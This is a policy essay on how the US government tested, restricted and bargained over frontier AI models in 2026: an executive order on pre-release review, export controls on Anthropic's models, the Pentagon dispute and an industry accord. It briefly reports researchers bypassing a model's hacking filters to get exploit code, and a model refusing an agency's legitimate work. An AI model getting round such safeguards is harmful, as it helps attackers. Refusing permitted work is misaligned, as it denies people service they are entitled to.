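A wait before release damages a country's technical lead less than a limit on training does, because a developer can keep working while officials test its finished model. During the wait, the company loses sales and the chance to learn from customers, so the most direct danger is that customers go elsewhere. A training limit holds back what the country's models can do, and a rival that ignores the limit can catch up.

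Delays also don't necessarily add up from one model to the next. If every model spends a month in review while the company works on its successor, the tenth model comes out a month late, just as the first did. The delay grows only if it also slows work on the next model, for example because the company needs the lost revenue to buy chips, or if models have to wait because there are too few testers. Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lets developers ask whether a model still "under development" will qualify for review, so some of the government's work could overlap with the company's own.

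Trump has used much the same argument against both kinds of measure. He cited the lead over China when he put off the voluntary review in May, and he answered Amodei's proposal in September with "Whoever wins AI, wins". The argument is stronger against Amodei's proposal, because a slowdown by American companies alone would give Chinese developers time to close the gap. Amodei had tried to meet that objection by calling for democratic governments to coordinate their safety standards and negotiate with authoritarian powers such as China, so that rivals would share the burden.

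### The order that Trump signed twelve days later

On 2 June Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony. Lennett found it nearly identical to the May draft, except that the maximum review period fell from 90 days to 30. Both versions banned using the order to create compulsory licensing.

Sacks called the shorter review period a "game changer" because companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases", according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). By his account, a month of testing need not set the United States back, and his objection to delay applied only to longer reviews. His fear of licensing is harder to reconcile with his support for the final text. He cited its ban on a licensing regime as reassurance, but the draft he had opposed contained the same ban, and a future president could rewrite a 30-day scheme as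 easily as a 90-day one.

It is less clear what Trump himself believed. One unnamed source told reporters that he "just hates regulation", which would explain the postponement whatever he thought about China. He was also under pressure to sign. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters had urged him to require tests, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order. In a poll of Republican voters published the day after the postponement, 79% favoured government testing before release, though the Future of Life Institute, which commissioned it, campaigns on the dangers of AI. Trump may have decided that the shorter review was harmless, or that refusing any review would damage him too much politically.

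A former federal official told CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* that the administration had limited its own options by promising no guardrails and then finding that it needed some. Its later actions fit that description. Over the summer, officials circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body for leading AI developers, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In June, the same month Trump signed the voluntary order, the White House used export-control law to ban Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for about two weeks. This was a far stronger intervention than the review he had called a possible "blocker".

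## The case for government control over who may use a model

A government may want to test a frontier model, use it, or keep others from using it. Testing requires a few weeks of access. Using the model requires continuing access, on terms that allow the agency's intended work. Keeping it from others requires power over who the developer may sell to, and the developer loses sales for as long as the restriction lasts.

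Officials can pursue any of these aims alone. UK AISI tests models that it has no power to hold back. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cut off access to two Anthropic models that government testers had already examined. The aims can also conflict. In the spring of 2026 the Pentagon was removing Anthropic's models from its systems as a security risk, while the NSA, part of the Pentagon, was reportedly deploying Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

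### Why deny a model to others

A foreign intelligence service can use a hacking model through an account, without having its weights, because the valuable part is the answers, such as a list of flaws in a power company's software or a working program that exploits one. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Washington stepped up its oversight of new models amid fears that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries would misuse them. Foreign developers could also use an account for distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs.

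Closing an account doesn't take back the answers its user has already received. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, thinks critics of export controls dismiss this point too easily. If a government waits for proof that a model gives an adversary something new, it may act too late. Officials may also have intelligence about who is behind an account that they can't share with the company.

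Denying foreigners access also appeals to people who worry about the American lead, because an export control is meant to hold a model back only from foreigners, whereas a delay for testing holds it back from everyone. In June, Commerce spokesman Benno Kass said the department had worked to keep America the global leader in AI "while safeguarding our security" (Fortune, 2026). In practice, Americans lost access too, because Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign.

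### The warning about Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which used the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners. Fable 5 went to the general public with filters that blocked hacking requests, including many harmless ones.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way around those filters. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the news to officials, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

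How much the researchers had unlocked is disputed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit. Hoefer adds that at least one security researcher who saw Amazon's work considered it defensive research, not a jailbreak.

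Anthropic's account is more detailed, but the company had a product to defend. Even if the flaws were minor, officials had some reason for concern, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using a model that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, and a limited way around them might have led to a broader one.

### The letter of 12 June

Officials and Anthropic disagree about the hours before the ban. A senior official told Fox Business that the company had been reckless and hadn't taken the request to fix the problem seriously. The official also said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat and out of reach. A source close to Anthropic denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that in the first call, officials gave no details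 and asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, later said that Anthropic had refused to pull the model back and was under export controls within two hours. The source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything. Both accounts could be true, since a company might well decline to withdraw a product at 90 minutes' notice but be willing to repair it.

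Another motive may have been fear that a China-linked group had got access to Mythos. Hoefer mentions a report that officials had this fear, but it rests on a single source, and Anthropic says nobody in government raised the matter with the company.

The letter is better documented, because Bloomberg saw a copy. According to Bloomberg's story, published in The Straits Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence to send either model abroad or let any foreigner use it, even inside the United States. He threatened civil and criminal penalties. He cited laws about technology that an adversary's military could use for intelligence, but did not explain why these two models needed restricting.

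Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 p.m. It applied even to the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

Anthropic objected to the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and it doubted that any developer could make a model immune to such bypasses. It argued that recalling every model with this kind of flaw would essentially stop new releases across the industry. But it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts".

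UK AISI's staff have found a way to bypass every system they have tested, which supports the point about immunity. But a bypass matters more when the model is more capable, so the government could have recalled Fable 5 without committing itself to recalling every other model.

### Trusted partners

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. Lutnick wrote again on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* first reported that Anthropic could provide Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex to the letter. The exemption covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's own, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's statement that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and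 standards and releases". He did not elaborate, and he reserved the right to change the licence requirements again, according to Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

The government had acted because of a gap in Fable 5's safeguards, yet it first released the version with fewer safeguards. This order makes sense given who could use each model. Officials knew the names of the organisations on the list for that version, which run or defend critical infrastructure, whereas anyone could open an account for Fable 5.

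OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day, also to a small group. DW reports that the government had asked it to limit the release to vetted partners. OpenAI said it had shown officials what the model could do before the release, and called the limited release a "short-term step" towards broader availability in the coming weeks. In a statement that the law firm Mayer Brown quotes on Mondaq, OpenAI also said it had told the government which partners were taking part. Semafor described the partners as government-approved, which is a different arrangement, since a company can share a list of partners without waiting for permission.

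OpenAI was responding to a request, but its main competitor had been without its two best models for two weeks. Executive Order 14409 can't be used to impose compulsory licensing, but the government didn't need the order to make its request persuasive.

### The end of the restrictions

Anthropic worked with officials on a new filter, which it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the original and updated safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, it is hard to see why the government needed to shut down the model worldwide. But CAISI may have been judging the safeguards as a whole, not the particular gap that Amazon's technique exploited.

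Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick announced on X on 30 June that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn". He cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands. In another post, quoted by Fortune (2026), he said the government had spent two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after an absence of nearly three weeks.

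By then the talks covered much more than one faulty filter. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* attributes the decision to security commitments by Anthropic, including earlier government access to future models. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, would get Mythos 5, even though it no longer needed a licence to supply them.

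### How online access became an export

Export controls usually apply when goods, software or technical information cross a border. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for civilian technology that also has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the 2018 act that lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which lets BIS tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach a military-intelligence user in a country of concern, such as China or Russia. BIS does this through an is-informed letter.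 It had already sent such letters to Nvidia about chips bound for China, though the subject of the June letter was new.

The regulations also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in the next room, the law treats this as an export to Canada, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. This is why Lutnick's letter affected foreigners inside the United States and members of Anthropic's own staff.

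Applying these rules to an online model was new. When a customer in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on the company's computers and the customer receives only an answer. BIS published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software remotely isn't an export unless the customer also receives the underlying technology or source code. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions ever since, and the opinions are still on the bureau's website.

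Commerce also appeared to treat the model itself as the controlled technology. A Biden-era rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only model weights. A control on weights stops a company from sending them abroad, while a control on the model can stop the company from serving customers.

### Was the letter lawful?

Mayer Brown doubts that Commerce has authority over remote access. Congress is considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS that authority, and this suggests that BIS doesn't already have it. The law also defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify such an item.

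Both points have reasonable replies. Legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. Hoefer notes that export rules have long covered software and electronic transfers of technical data, and that the encryption disputes of the 1990s settled that a government can control intangible code. Reddie describes the regulations as flexible and explains that access to a model might count as a deemed export because it would be like giving someone controlled technical knowledge. But a user who gets a program from Fable 5 hasn't learned how to build Fable 5, so the comparison fits some of the model's answers better than others.

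The letter's worldwide reach is harder to defend. Section 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence in particular countries, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for using it to require a licence for every foreigner. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign spies. A defender of the letter could add that a control limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese agency can open an account through a company in another country. That may justify strict checks on customers, but hardly a ban on Anthropic's own Canadian or British engineers, whom the company could identify.

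In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the consultation and public-notice process that the 2018 act requires before the government controls an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and whether other models, including open-weight ones, had the same abilities. The department could cite urgency to justify any departure from that process, but urgency wouldn't explain why it singled out one developer.

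Hoefer thinks the answer to the last question depends on which of two tests the government is applying. Under the first, it would restrict a model only if the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic's finding about Kimi K2.7 is then a powerful objection, at least for Amazon's technique, because Chinese developers had already published a model that could do the same. Under the second, the government would restrict any model with a sensitive ability, whatever else is available. That test is easier to administer but could cover almost every frontier model. Hoefer writes that CAISI can measure what models can do, but there is no published standard for which results should lead to which restrictions.

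A court may never settle these points. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. But Lutnick withdrew the controls, which removed much of the reason for a judge to rule on them.

### Why the government wants models on its own terms

A week before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells defence and intelligence agencies to get the most advanced models quickly and from several suppliers, so that their staff don't have worse tools than the public. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the aim as putting the best systems "into the hands of America’s warfighters and intelligence professionals".

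The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, as far as the law permits. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year, including for testing, so the government could keep testing a company's models after it stopped buying them.

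A commander who plans an operation around a model needs to know that it will work the next day, even if the company's executives dislike the operation. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration, argues that a supplier's ability to withhold or alter important technology is a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage.

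Critics worry about what the government would do with a model once nobody else could limit it. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC says the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties. The memorandum does forbid unlawful surveillance. Whether that is enough depends on how well existing law fits AI, one of the questions on which Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed.

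### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history of what followed.

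Anthropic argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run weapons by itself, and that lawmakers hadn't foreseen what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February, but gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

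Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early March, under two laws.

Michael had set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo. He feared that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain backdoors. He also complained that the company had grown more hostile in the press. Yet two days later he emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here".

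The fear of remote interference proved unfounded in court. Anthropic showed that it can't see, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not dispute this. The usage restrictions existed only in the contract.

A better argument for the Pentagon is that Anthropic could train its next model to refuse certain military tasks. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals in 2025, though it was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Testing could have helped here, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before approving it. The court noted that the government's record didn't explain why such tests would fail to reveal hidden biases.

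### Two courts on the supply-chain label

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. She also found that officials had denied it a fair chance to respond and had misapplied the law, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". The Pentagon could still choose another supplier. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*, the Pentagon intended to finish removing Anthropic's products by 30 September.

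On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that this case was decided under a different statute, which covers the risk that a person may "otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that this doesn't require malice, and that it was enough that Anthropic trains Claude and could influence what later versions will do. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but that the law was concerned with what the company does, not why.

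The wording of the two laws explains much, but not all, of the difference. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for its punishment. The appeals court saw no causal connection and attributed the designation to the failed contract talks. Lin's conclusion fits the public evidence better, since Michael's own memo listed the company's dealings with the press among the reasons its risk level had risen. The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" also seems very broad, because every developer shapes its model through training and almost any could qualify.

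The second ruling keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but other agencies can use it. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

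### Export controls as leverage

In October Michael linked the government's power to restrict a model with its wish for cooperative suppliers. He had just become a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, with responsibility for its relations with AI companies. Stan (2026) reports in *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* that Michael agreed, when asked, that export controls were an appropriate way to do so. He pointed to past limits on exporting encryption and cited the June episode as proof that the government would act. He added that Anthropic's return to the Pentagon was not up for discussion.

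A credible threat of government action is useful because officials who find a dangerous flaw can't wait for Congress, and a company that knows they can act will probably respond to them. But Michael's remarks make it harder to regard the government's testing scheme as voluntary, because a developer that declines to show officials its next model now has to consider whether it will be able to sell the model abroad.

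The legal basis for such a threat is also weaker than the June letter's. Section 744.22(b) requires an unacceptable risk that foreign military intelligence will obtain something, and a company doesn't create that risk by refusing to cooperate with the government. If the company had also criticised the government, Lin's ruling on retaliation would help it in court.

But it might not go to court. Another law firm's article on Mondaq points out that Anthropic sued the Pentagon within a week of receiving its formal designation, but chose to negotiate with Commerce in June. The company had recently filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of more than $900 billion, and its best models were offline.

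## What developers want, and the terms they agreed with Washington

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June 2026, Anthropic proposed a law giving officials the authority to block or deter dangerous releases. The Commerce Department did something similar two days later when it cut off Anthropic's best models.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also proposed outside testing that summer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that the heads of all three companies wanted outsiders to test frontier models before their public release. The differences between their plans show what each company hoped to gain and avoid.

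### What the three leading developers proposed

All three wanted to know in advance how testing would work and how long it would take. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated the day Trump signed Executive Order 14409, proposes eventually requiring CAISI to test the most capable models before public release. The law would set CAISI a deadline, and a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed it. CAISI could recommend changes but not stop a release.

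Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who reviewed the plan line by line, points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the strength of such a requirement depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up. If the centre had too few staff, developers could lawfully release models that it hadn't finished testing.

Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a stricter rule. Developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

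Anthropic's plan has the strongest sanctions but no fixed wait before each release. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposed that developers test their own models, publish the results and regularly bring in an independent evaluator. A government agency could fine a developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed a problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. The framework offers lawmakers a range of options and suggests that they could begin with a lighter one, although Axios described the proposal as a power to block releases from the first day.

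Developers also want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic would let them redact secrets from public reports, but the evaluator would see the full version and promise not to disclose details such as a model's architecture, size or cost. OpenAI would allow similar redactions. Khan thinks OpenAI's categories are broad enough to cover almost anything, and suggests that developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator that could check the redactions.

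Anthropic asked for equal treatment too. The agency would have to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. Commerce's letter to Anthropic, which applied to one developer and gave no explanation, would not have met those requirements. Hassabis wanted the rules to cover every frontier model, regardless of its country of origin or whether its weights were public. That would prevent a Chinese competitor from avoiding the tests Google had to take, at least in the American market. The rules would be hard to enforce against a model that anyone can download, although the government could forbid American companies to host it.

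The companies disagree more about state laws. OpenAI wants a federal law to override state rules on the same frontier risks. Anthropic would accept this only if the law were at least as strict as the strongest measures in Anthropic's own plan, and it urged Congress to leave state laws alone until then, according to the Miami Herald's *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026). Khan warns that Congress could abolish state rules quickly, while CAISI might need years to develop the tests meant to replace them.

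OpenAI also proposed that federal agencies stop using frontier models that hadn't undergone a recognised safety evaluation. This would give every developer a commercial reason to submit its models and would help companies that already had testing agreements, including OpenAI.

### The other large companies

Microsoft, xAI, Meta and Nvidia have said less about how testing should work. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman all praised the Hassabis plan, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. Praising a rival's essay commits them to little, but Microsoft and xAI had also signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, which is better evidence that they can accept government testing.

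Meta's position is less clear. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, the company denied that Mark Zuckerberg had helped stop the May order and said he spoke to Trump only after the president had dropped it. In July, Axios heard that Zuckerberg was writing his own policy memo.

Nvidia sells chips to most of the other developers and publishes open-weight models, so it gains when more companies build AI. When the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open models in August, Nvidia opposed it (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). A ban would have removed some competition for Nvidia's own models but might also have set a precedent for restricting open weights in general.

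### Smaller and open-weight developers

A testing requirement is a proportionally larger burden for a small company than for a large one. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated review, and Axios noted that start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Critics fear regulatory capture, in which the companies subject to a rule shape it to suit themselves.

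Anthropic tried to meet this objection with a size threshold. Its rules would apply only to a company that trains models using more than 10^25 calculations (ten trillion trillion) and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with ten employees would be exempt. OpenAI promised to target only the most capable systems but gave no numerical threshold. Khan compares OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes able to compete with the leaders.

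Some people thought that exempting open-weight models from the government's testing scheme would help companies trying to catch up, because they would face fewer obstacles. Others worried that the exemption would put open-weight models at a disadvantage, because customers would prefer closed models that seemed to have government approval. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, found that companies working with open weights weren't sure whether they could submit a model voluntarily.

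### Section 3 of the executive order

The scheme comes from section 3 of Executive Order 14409. Trump gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set it up, in consultation with several other offices.

Clause (a) calls for a classified threshold of hacking ability at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that determination after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that developers may therefore not know beforehand whether a model qualifies, and that the public can't comment on the standard. The firm also expects foreign developers to hesitate to give a model to an American intelligence agency.

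Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department had been fighting over who would control the testing, according to Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*. Putting the NSA in charge settled that dispute, at least on paper. OpenAI wanted CAISI at the centre, but the order doesn't name it. The order includes Commerce only as one of the offices to consult, through CAISI's parent institute.

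Clause (b) says the agencies must design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building will qualify as a covered model, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public release. Many reports don't distinguish between the two, including CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, which refers only to 30 days before release. If a developer planned to give a model to banks and power companies on 1 October, government access could start on 1 September, and the public would get the model some time after the partners. The order doesn't limit how long the partusers' stage may last.

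OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gives some idea of how long that stage could last. The company released the model to a small group on 26 June and, after negotiations and testing with Commerce, to the public about two weeks later. If a full government review had come first, public customers would have waited about six weeks, which is still short but longer than the 30 days most accounts suggest.

The government's access is subject to confidentiality and intellectual property protections and to rules against leaks by insiders, but the order leaves the details to the framework. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a developer worried about its secrets would need a separate agreement. Nor could it use the order to sue officials who kept a model for 40 days.

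The choice of partners matters commercially because a bank that gets a strong model early can repair its software before its competitors. Ropes & Gray expects a tiered market in which some companies regularly get the best models first. Developers would like to reward good customers, while officials may care more about a rural hospital or a water company. The order calls for the two sides to collaborate but gives no procedure for settling disagreements.

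Clause (c) bans compulsory licensing, but it limits only what officials can do under "this section". It does not affect their powers under other laws, such as the export law that Commerce used against Anthropic ten days later.

### How 90 days became 30

Developers had been bargaining over the length of the review since at least May, when some wanted 14 days instead of the draft's 90, according to Gold and Holmes. Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026) cites a New York Times report of a range from 14 to 90 days, which suggests officials had considered the companies' figure before the planned signing ceremony. The final limit is 30 days, 16 more than those companies wanted.

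The 90-day and 30-day periods probably had the same end point. The lobbying firm BGR Group (2026) compared the two texts and found only two notable differences, the number of days and the addition of the commerce secretary to the officials consulted. CyberScoop, however, described the 90 days as running until public release. If they did, and the 30 days ran only until release to partners, the cut would be less significant.

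The government still sets the standard for covered models and has a say in who gets them early. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought David Sacks had won the battle to delay the order but "lost the war".

For some developers, a predictable review mattered at least as much as a short one. A company can plan its launch around a known 30-day wait, but not around a demand by phone to withdraw a product within 90 minutes. In July Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that government testers were already examining models before the framework was complete. He concluded from this experience that developers needed "a consistent and repeatable approach" (Lehane 2026, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*).

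### The August framework

Officials finished the framework by the deadline at the start of August and presented it to companies at the White House on 4 August. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, a Croatian account of reporting by Axios. The companies had pressed to be told early whether the rules would cover their future models. The White House decided not to publish the framework and planned to show the criteria for covered models only to the developers and researchers who needed them.

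The public knows about the framework only through leaks. According to Nolan, it covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national-security risk, but a person familiar with the briefing said that officials hadn't clearly defined either condition. Officials from several agencies would share the reviewing. They asked for versions as close to launch as possible.

The request for near-final versions makes the tests more useful, because a model's abilities and safeguards can change late in training. It also makes delay more likely. A developer might use the review period to finish an early version, but with a near-final one it may have little left to do except wait.

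A reported restriction on staff could make waiting even more damaging for developers. Submitted models would stay in high-security environments that log all access, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes this to mean that a company's own staff might have to restrict their use of the model during the review. If so, the company couldn't freely use its best model to help build the next one, and a month of testing could slow research as well as sales. But the leaked wording could also mean that the restriction applies only to the copy the government is testing, since the order calls for protection against insider threats.

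In September Altman said OpenAI had submitted its model Astra for review and found the experience "productive", according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results or even disclose that a review took place.

### The plan for an industry regulator

While officials worked on the framework, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a more permanent arrangement. His model, like Hassabis's, was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

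Hassabis published his plan for a testing body on 14 July. Independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. AI companies would fund the body so it could afford skilled staff and computing power. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) described the plan as politically astute, because a body at arm's length from the government, with voluntary tests at first, might satisfy a president who had ruled out licensing.

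Bloomberg reported within days that the White House was reviewing Bessent's version, under which the new regulator would report to the SEC. The plan was meant to appeal to banks worried about cyberattacks and to developers tired of improvised decisions. Officials worked faster after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and shares in AI companies fell. Sacks, by contrast, blamed the Chinese model on America "tying itself in knots", partly by seeking government approval of AI models. But the American restrictions had begun only about five weeks earlier, so they can hardly explain how Moonshot built a model that large.

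A regulator that depends on industry for money and expertise might be reluctant to give a large company a bad result. Hassabis's independent majority on the board would help, as would federal supervision, though the SEC's experience is in financial markets. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, accepted that the FINRA model could work and argued that choosing the type of institution had never been the hard part. Khan's criticism of OpenAI's plan applies here too. There are no agreed methods for measuring some of the risks that developers want tested, such as loss of control over a model, and a new regulator would have to invent them.

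The administration's draft order for a self-regulatory body had stalled by late August, as The Information reported.

### The accord and the task force

The White House accord of 29 September, which six companies signed but Microsoft did not, is much looser. The one-page document calls for four layers of control at each company, according to NDTV Profit (2026). The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an outside auditor assesses it, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed.

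None of the four layers involves a government test. The accord has no penalties, and it leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply. Anthropic had warned in June that companies might shop around for a lenient evaluator, and suggested that the government rate evaluators and assign good ones at random. The accord has no such protection. It does say that it may "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", so its signatories would find it awkward to oppose a similar law on principle.

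Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, with the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge, the Washington Examiner reported. Members of the task force met the companies, including Musk's SpaceX, on 3 December to agree dates for carrying out the accord, according to a White House account relayed by CNA (2026).

| Layer of control | What the companies agreed on 3 December |
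|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, which was not possible under the September text. They also suggest an answer to the question about auditors. If each company hires its own auditor, the auditor's fee comes from the company it is judging. Public companies also hire their own accountants, but those accountants work to common standards and answer to a regulator.

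The summer's hacking incidents evidently influenced the terms. The controls are supposed to ensure that models don't get into computer systems "in unexpected ways".

### What each side has to bargain with

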